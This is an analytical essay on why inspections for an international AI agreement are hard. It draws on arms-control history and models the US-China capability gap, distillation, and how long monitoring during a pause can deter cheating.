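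Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise thresholds and that states can begin with limited interventions and explain their concerns as they go. This would make each mistake less harmful, and talks might clear up some false alarms. Rivals could also choose a threshold that is easier to observe, such as the total size of a data centre, but they would then be threatening many commercial projects. On present evidence, rivals can probably see enough to threaten a very large construction programme, but probably not enough to make a reliable threat against a particular use of computers that are already running.

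## Why inspections can reveal more than compliance

A state that wanted to reassure its rival about the work in its data centres could let inspectors in. States have rarely agreed to similar inspections, even for weapons that are much easier to count than AI systems.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that many states refuse arms control because access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal information that weakens the inspected state. This is the *transparency-security trade-off*. The world spent $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less if they agreed to limit what they built. Their failure to agree is usually explained by each side's fear that the other would cheat in secret. But a state can prove that it is complying by giving its rival enough access, so that fear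 does not explain why so many states refuse.

### How the model works

The model has two states, a *host* that may build new weapons and an *inspector* that wants to prevent this. They dispute a set of issues, and each period runs as follows.

1. The inspector either starts a conflict or offers the host a share of what they dispute. A conflict may be a war, sanctions or an arms build-up.
2. The host opens itself to inspections or stays closed. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and rejection also leads to conflict.
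3. If it accepts, the host secretly decides whether to try to arm.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. If it fails, the inspector may still detect it, and is more likely to do so if the host is open.

Without an agreement, the host stays closed and tries to arm, because an armed host can demand a larger share. The inspector either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that the host stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. The host gains nothing by hiding its efforts to arm, since the inspector already expects them.

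An agreement can spare both states these costs. The host promises not to arm, and the inspector offers it a larger share in return. If either catches the other breaking the agreement, competition resumes. With some letters changed, the conditions for a deal use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now (less than 1) |
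| c | The host's cost for one attempt to arm |
| λ | The chance that one attempt succeeds |
| D₀, D₁ | The chance that the inspector detects a failed attempt without inspections (D₀) and with them (D₁) |
| N | What the host can expect once it has armed |
| U, V | What the inspector (U) and the host (V) can expect if there is no deal |
| X | What the inspector can expect from a conflict that it starts while the host is open |
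| T | The total value of the disputed issues over all periods, 1 ÷ (1 − δ) |
| S | What the two states save by having a deal, T − U − V |

A deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + D₀(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − V) − c.

The right side is the host's temptation to cheat, which is the expected benefit of arming minus the cost of trying. The left side is what the host puts at risk. S is the most the inspector can pay for compliance without ending up worse off than with no deal. The host loses this payment if its attempt to arm succeeds, or if the attempt fails and the inspector detects it.

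Satellites and spies can be enough to monitor an agreement if the temptation to cheat is small. For example, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

If satellites and spies are not enough, the host can admit inspectors. A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions:

δ[λ + D₁(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − V) − c

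1 + δX + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − c ≤ T.

The upper condition is the earlier test with better detection. If the inspector would rather punish cheating by starting a conflict while the host is open, each state's value from that conflict replaces U and V. The lower condition requires the deal to give each state at least as much as its best way out, when the two together have only T to share. The inspector's way out, worth X, is to use what it has learned to attack the host or build more weapons than the host. The host's is to expel the inspectors and arm openly. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the states have already divided by the time the host decides.

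Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the host was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect detection, the inspector would know at once if the host cheated. The host would arm only as fast as it would without a deal, and the inspector would respond no more slowly. Signing would leave neither state weaker and would save both money, and a deal could work even if detection were imperfect.

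The possibility of hidden arming does not by itself block a deal, because the host could remove it by allowing inspections. The host refuses because the inspector cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. Coe and Vaynman thus trace the failure to the inspector's commitment problem, which leaves the inspector uninformed about what the host is doing.

Their proof assumes that a host can make only modest progress in one period, so the inspector has time to respond. AI systems that developed their own successors might advance too quickly for that. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change their results, but that many would make a deal harder to sustain, because a host that complies may be punished anyway.

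### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose the host gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if the inspector catches it. If D is the chance of detection, the host's expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − D) − 20D, or 30 − 50D, so it complies if D is at least 0.6. The inspector gets 12 from keeping the deal, but it also learns more about the host by inspecting more closely. Exploiting what it learns is worth 15D if the site holds few other secrets and 25D if it holds many.

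| Chance of detection | Host's gain from cheating | Inspector's gain from exploiting, few secrets | Inspector's gain from exploiting, many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.8 | −10 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.9 | −15 | 13.5 | 22.5 |

When the host has few secrets, a deal is possible if the level of inspection, D, is between 0.6 and 0.8. Below 0.6 the host cheats, and above 0.8 the inspector gains more from exploiting what it knows than from keeping the deal. When the host has many secrets, the inspector keeps the deal only if D is at most 0.48, but the host would cheat at that level, so no level of inspection satisfies both states.

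They could still reach a deal if the host lost 70 when caught. The host would then comply when D is at least 0.3, so any D from 0.3 to 0.48 would work. Satellites would also help. If they already gave the inspector a 0.4 chance of detection, and the inspector learned anything new only from inspections, exploiting that information would be worth 25(D − 0.4). A deal would then be possible for any D from 0.6 to 0.88, even at the site with many secrets.

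### Iraq and the interwar talks

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq from 1990 to 2003, on the Cold War and on arms talks between the world wars. They chose settings that differ in period, weapons and type of government. In each, they look at what officials thought they could detect from outside and what officials feared inspectors would see. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it.

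After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not verify this from outside. It had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, and it learned of most of the biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family dispute.

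Inspectors could have found out whether Iraq was hiding weapons, but some of the sites they most needed to see were also essential to Saddam Hussein's personal security. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who visited them could also learn how to get past his guards. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

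Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is hard to establish. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered one of the palaces within weeks, but the United States invaded four months later. Perhaps no inspection would have satisfied a government that wanted Saddam gone.

In the interwar period, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but they would not matter much. By contrast, a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army at short notice.

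Inspectors had coped with these difficulties in Germany after the First World War, and France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement. Britain refused. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. Inspections would have revealed the shortages to possible enemies, and ministers also feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

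Another possible explanation is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in the conference records or in internal British and American discussions. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

### SALT I and the INF Treaty

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By the time of SALT I, the United States could count missile silos reliably by satellite, so it stopped asking for inspections. The agreement limited silos and submarines rather than missiles because the missiles themselves were not visible by satellite. The terms had also changed. A freeze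 in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, whereas SALT I allowed it more land-based missiles than the United States.

The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) are a closer comparison because both rounds concerned the same type of missile. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites. In the round from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit factories working on radar and stealth technology. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether. Critics called the "anytime, anywhere" demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

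In the 1985–1987 negotiating round, the United States asked for continuous access to only one Soviet missile factory. That factory made both the permitted SS-25 and the banned SS-20, which had identical first stages. An X-ray scanner at the exit measured the second stage, which differed, without showing inspectors the details of the permitted missile.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much inspections would harm them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Akhromeev objected to inspections of Soviet forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of the divisions there. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the armed forces were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment, and that inspections would have little effect on the balance of power.

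The 1987 treaty banned the missiles and provided for inspections, as the model predicts for a mild trade-off. But the Soviet leadership had also changed between the two rounds. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some inspections seemed necessary. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

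The Soviet Union regarded compulsory inspections as espionage. According to a 1963 American government paper, its main worry was that inspectors would collect extra information about targets. A lesser concern was that inspectors would be a source of authority on Soviet territory that the leadership did not control.

The trade-off explains why Moscow disliked inspections, but it does not easily explain why the two governments could not agree on five a year. If Soviet leaders could accept three, a few more would probably have revealed little new. Neither number came from a scientific calculation, and Daley describes both as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept.

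In Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide what counts as adequate within that range. For example, a state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and said that any chance of it made a treaty unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and avoid leaving other traces. Physics did not settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about how much risk to accept.

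Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that if inspections had no military downside, a government could end the argument at home by accepting as many as its most suspicious legislators demanded. That would satisfy legislators who sincerely fear cheating, but not opponents who would reject a treaty however good the monitoring was, since they can always ask for more. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted on its own territory, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted the moral high ground.

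An agreement on AI would bring similar arguments. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run they must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. The question would keep coming up as algorithms improved, because a developer could get more capability from a run below the agreed size.

### Which technologies are hard to inspect

States have limited some technologies that have both civilian and military uses, but not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. A technology that is hard to distinguish needs closer inspection. *Integration* is how widely a country uses the technology across its armed forces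 and economy. Inspectors who examine a highly integrated technology are likely to learn about many things besides compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe apply these variables to 24 weapon technologies. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Treaties were relatively easy to verify. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspections. |
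| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States accepted close inspection of some activities, but not every case produced an agreement. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plants can make material for power stations or bombs. But inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their civilian nuclear industry, but they did not mention any wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

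Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused, but could not find a way for Moscow to verify that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could create an unacceptable risk.

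The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so the breakdown in relations that followed the invasion does not explain why they stalled. The same two governments were still able to sign the SALT II agreement on missiles in June 1979.

The only treaty in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no permanent inspection system. But five cases are not many, and Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves, using a codebook. They also offer a different explanation for SALT I. Missiles had moved into underground silos by about 1970, while space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch sites, so the two became easier to tell apart. Satellites also improved over the same period, which makes the two effects difficult to separate.

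In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to limit its military uses to fail. This extrapolates from their data, which cover only technologies that can serve as weapons or carry them. The data exclude technologies such as electricity that improve other weapons, and by that rule would also exclude AI in general. They suggest that states might do better to restrict how they use AI than to limit the systems themselves, although other states could then respond only after a violation had done damage.

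### Inspecting an AI data centre

An AI data centre is easier to monitor than a biology laboratory because it is larger. But Daley points out that the same computers may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who checked what the computers were doing could learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, so states would be unlikely to let them in.

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what data passes over the network and what the computers are training. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could redirect its computers in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. They might also show how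 a leading company organises its most valuable process.

A host could also fear that monitoring devices in its data centres contain backdoors. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states may hide backdoors in infrastructure they develop with a rival. Even so, they consider research into verification methods one of the more suitable subjects for joint work.

Limiting the size of every data centre, whatever its purpose, would avoid many of these disclosures but would also restrict commercial projects. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar period, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been easier to monitor but very expensive for the economy.

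### Whether the leader or the follower loses more

In Coe and Vaynman's extended model, where two states inspect each other, a deal with inspections fails if the trade-off is too severe for either of them. It is not always obvious which state has more to fear from inspections. In 1951 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspections of American atomic research. But it thought the United States would gain more of the general information that inspectors pick up incidentally, because Soviet society was so closed.

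Whether an AI inspection would hurt the leader or the follower more depends on what inspectors examine. A count of chips would mainly hurt a follower that had fewer than its rival believed, because the leader could then demand better terms or tighten export controls where the shortage was worst. Detailed records of training runs would probably hurt the leader more, because they could expose its methods. This harm would also be harder to undo. The leader could not take back a method its rival had learned, even though the follower could eventually make up a chip shortage.

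Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the sites, which fits the United States better than China. But their concern is mainly military and political secrets, and much of what a country trailing in AI would like to learn belongs to those civilian companies.

Copying also differs from the exploitation in their model. In the model, an inspector must break the deal to profit from what it learns, so its interest in keeping the deal can restrain it. A follower that learned a better training method could use it quietly and remain in the agreement.

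A leader therefore cannot rely on the follower's wish to keep the agreement. It has to count the leak as a loss from joining, represented by k in the participation condition. This loss grows as inspections become closer.

### Better analysis and better spying

AI can help verify an agreement, for instance by searching satellite images and chip-use records for signs of a forbidden training run. But in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman warns that a tool that is better at detecting violations may also be better at finding military weaknesses. The danger is smaller if the inspected state can confirm that the tool collects only what the agreement allows.

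Daley thinks that with AI these difficulties reinforce one another. A state that fears spying restricts the data it shares, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's politicians and security agencies then call for closer inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis can speed up this cycle because it extracts more from the same records. An analyst could learn how often a company runs experiments from a series of simple reports about chip use, especially by comparing them with the company's electricity consumption and hiring. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems might learn from records its rival has kept.

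The worked example suggests that better analysis could prevent an agreement if it increased the value of the secrets an inspector got from each visit more than it increased detection. If it doubled both, the inspector could make half as many visits and learn no more secrets than before, so the range of possible deals would not change. If detection doubled but the value of the secrets tripled, exploiting the secrets from half as many visits would be worth 22.5D instead of 15D, and no deal would be possible. Nobody has measured how these two gains compare for AI data centres. Better analysis of satellite images could make agreement easier, because a state that learns more from outside needs fewer inspections.

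Daley offers no case in which the whole cycle has occurred, and in the INF talks the opposite happened. Once American officials understood what Soviet inspectors might see, they asked for less access and accepted that some violations could go undetected. An AI agreement might follow the same course if both governments wanted it enough. But Daley says that a state that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to take part.

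Katzke and Futerman suggest in *The Manhattan Trap* that states could also keep their most sensitive work away from inspectors by housing it separately. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports this, since inspections are less dangerous when a site holds few other secrets. They cite the nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

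Separate sites would protect military and intelligence work better than they would protect training methods, because the methods are in use on the computers that inspectors need to check. Separate sites would also give a state somewhere to hide a forbidden training run. A closed military data centre with enough advanced chips could be used to train a model, whereas an Iranian base without centrifuges could not be used to enrich uranium. The states could agree to keep closed sites too small for this and check their size and power supply from outside, but they would still have to rule out a run split among several sites.

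## How a shrinking lead changes the prospects for agreement

As a leading state's advantage shrinks, it has less to protect, so it gives away less by admitting inspectors. But it also has less time to react if the other side cheats.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

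Other comparisons are between *closed* models, which people can use only through the developer, and *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, a difference of 8 points on the index, or about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day from January to late May, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as equal if it scores higher in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months.

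The comparison between open and closed models overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models, because the leading open models are mostly Chinese. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. But some strong Chinese models are closed, and some American ones are open.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about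 as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, including two that the developer could not have trained on, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model on cyber tasks was six to seven months behind in October.

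| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
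| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures probably understate the leader's advantage. Leading American companies keep some of their best models to themselves, and open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

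Developers' own results can be even more favorable. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch placed the same model six to seven months behind. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, but a small difference in scores can represent months of work.

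It is not clear that the lead is shrinking. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed, but Epoch found that the overall gap between open and closed models grew slightly, from an average of three months up to October 2025 to four months in 2026. The evidence fits a fluctuating lead of roughly half a year better than it fits a steady decline.

### How knowledge reaches a follower

A follower advances partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Published papers make methods available to everyone at once. A researcher who moves to a foreign company brings knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed.

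When a company releases a model openly, it gives away the model's parameters and cannot take them back. Parameters can also be stolen. Barnett puts those of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A follower with stolen parameters can run and modify the model, but the parameters don't include instructions for training the next one.

In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can copy much of the rival model's behaviour this way without seeing its code, training data or parameters. The leader can guard against theft by securing its data centres, but distillation uses the same access that the leader sells to customers.

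American accusations of distillation have become part of the dispute over how Chinese companies keep up. In June 2026, researchers at the American company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. GPT-5.5 had come out about two months earlier, so if the accusation is right, knowledge can spread very quickly. But a resemblance between two models is weak evidence of distillation, because developers also train on web pages that contain text written by other companies' models. Records of who sent large numbers of questions to the American models would be better evidence.

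Distillation may also have limits. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well behind American models at offensive cyber tasks, although it beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A follower can copy only the answers it can obtain, and American companies restrict their models' help with hacking. Outsiders also cannot distill a model that a company keeps to itself or shares only with selected partners.

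### How long it takes to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens when a leader stops and a follower keeps going. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. *Diffusion*, which covers everything it learns from the leader, closes a fixed fraction of whatever gap remains, f. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

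T = ln(1 + fG/a) ÷ f.

For example, let G = 100, a = 3.4 and f = 0.132. At first the follower gains 16.6 units a month, 13.2 of them from diffusion. At that speed it would close the gap in six months, but diffusion slows as the follower has less left to learn. After six months it is still 31 units behind and diffusion adds only about 4 units a month, so it needs another six months to catch up. A leader with a six-month lead can therefore stop for a year before the follower catches up.

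In Gan's main calculation, research speeds up because computing power doubles every six months and more capable AI systems make researchers more productive. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. If development continues at full speed, AI surpasses human scientists in every field 18 months later. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The calculation fits them only if diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured.

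A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by improving security or by restricting the follower's research, for instance with export controls on chips. In Gan's scenario, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The calculation leaves out what these measures would cost and whether they would work.

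If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips, so a country that later broke the agreement in secret could advance faster than at the start. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.61 after a year of compliance, and to 5.74 after two years. The leader's *response window* is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later.

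### Enough monitoring, at a price both will pay

To find out when an agreement can hold, Gan gives each country four possible payoffs. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the technology is worth another 4. If only one country advances, it takes all of this control. Otherwise, each expects half. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

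| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B: break out while the rival waits | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R: both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| W: wait while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Monitoring changes the incentives because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which leaves both with the race payoff. The threat to restart is credible because the cheated country gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

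Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would uncover a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The chance that a cheater escapes discovery throughout the window is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w.

With these payoffs, the right side is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w, or 0.383 ÷ w. Halving the response window therefore doubles the monitoring the countries need.

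They will not pay for unlimited monitoring, however. Each gains C − R = 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and each unit of m costs it 27. Monitoring that cost more than 1.5 would leave both worse off than a race, so

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ 27 = 0.056.

The two limits are equal when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the countries could still deter cheating but would not consider it worthwhile.

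| Months since the pause began | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed, m | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column falls below 1.0, the value of racing, in month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until at least month 31.8. After that the game no longer applies, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot agree even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the last workable date is month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

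Monitoring at these thresholds is just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable, but on the first day of the pause it would catch only 32% of secret programmes in time. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching a secret programme in time would need about six times as much monitoring. By the same formula, that would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperation.

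An agreement can also last longer if it commits both countries to equally good safety research during the pause and they can verify this. The pause then becomes safer, and each country has more to lose by ending it. In Gan's illustration, this extends cooperation to month 25.5.

### How far to trust these dates

Gan's study is a working paper by a single economist, and it describes its numbers as illustrative. Nobody knows how much governments value control of advanced AI, or what it costs to monitor a pause. The direction of the main result is more reliable than its dates. If chips accumulate while capability stands still, a secret programme can move faster the later it starts. An agreement that also limited new chips would weaken this effect.

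The payoffs assume that a cheater wins control by overtaking the leader's frozen systems, but in the scenario this may not be enough. If the follower breaks out while the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the frozen systems but then has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would decide the outcome only if the follower could use it before then, perhaps for sabotage or military threats.

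The game also assumes lower risks than the scenario it accompanies. In the scenario, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe with 80% probability. A leader that believed this would rather let the follower win than race against it, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Six months of safety research would lower the risk enough to make the threat credible, so cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Extreme fear of AI can therefore weaken an agreement that depends on the threat of racing, even though it makes both countries more eager for an agreement.

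The monitoring cost covers only resources such as inspectors and equipment. It omits what the inspected state reveals about itself, the loss that Coe and Vaynman consider central. Suppose that the leader also loses secrets worth 0.3, a fifth of its gain from cooperating, as soon as inspections begin. Its gain falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the shortest workable response window rises from 6.89 months to about 8.6. The last workable date then moves from month 18.9 to about month 12, which shortens the agreement's life by more than a third.

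### Less to protect, less time to respond

A smaller lead can make agreement easier in two ways. If the follower already knows most of the leader's methods, inspectors can reveal little that would help it, so the disclosure loss is smaller. The leader also expects to gain less from a race, so under the participation condition it will accept a smaller share of the benefits.

In Gan's model, the follower gains less from an agreement and has more reason to break it if the leader would win 60% of control in a race instead of half. With the same response window, cooperation lasts only until month 2.9 in that case, compared with month 18.9 at an even split. A follower that has become a stronger competitor, and gets terms that reflect this, has more to lose by cheating.

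But a stronger follower usually needs less time to catch up. If it has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original price of monitoring, no agreement is possible even on the first day, but at half that price the two countries could start one.

A lead measured in months can hide this difference. Two followers may both be six months behind, one because it copies quickly and the other because it does strong research of its own. The copier slows as it approaches a leader that has stopped, but the researcher does not. In the model, a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own work catches up in six months at most, which is too fast for an agreement on the original terms. The benchmark gaps between American and Chinese models do not distinguish these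 cases. Evidence of distillation would therefore be useful to the leader, apart from any complaint about stolen work, because a follower that depends on distillation would have more trouble exploiting a pause.

When the two countries are level, a cheater takes the lead at once, so how long cooperation can last depends on how large a lead the cheater needs. An agreement cannot start if a secret programme must gain the equivalent of six months' progress at full speed to win, but cooperation can last until month 12.4 if the programme must gain 12 months' progress.

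Disclosing secrets can still harm the leader when its lead is small. When two countries are nearly level, one undisclosed training method may determine which is ahead, so the leader may guard it more closely than it would guard one of many advantages. Military secrets in the same data centres also keep their value even if the lead shrinks. The leader's loss from disclosure may therefore shrink more slowly than its response window as the lead narrows.

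### Bargaining early or waiting

A leader that expects its lead to shrink has reason to negotiate while it can still ask for good terms. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning a race for benefits worth 100, and an agreement would give it a share of those benefits equal to its chance of winning. It could wait a year to see whether its chance rises to 80% or falls to 60%, but the delay would reduce its benefits by 5. If it could still reach an agreement in either case, waiting would leave it better off only if it were more than 75% sure that its chance would rise.

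If a smaller lead would leave too little time to respond to cheating, the two countries would have to race. A race would reduce the leader's payoff by 15, to 45, so the leader should wait only if it is at least 86% sure of pulling ahead.

Protecting secrets, however, gives the leader a reason to delay. If inspections today would expose methods worth 10 that the follower will discover for itself within a year, an agreement now is worth only 60 to the leader.

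| | Agreement still possible if the lead shrinks | No agreement possible if the lead shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| No loss from disclosure | 75% | 86% |
| Secrets worth 10 now and nothing in a year | 25% | 57% |

*How sure the leader must be that its lead will grow before waiting pays*

A leader whose valuable secrets will soon be out of date can therefore have good reason to delay an agreement, even if it expects its lead to shrink. It has much less reason to delay if the secrets will keep their value, because revealing them later would still be a loss.

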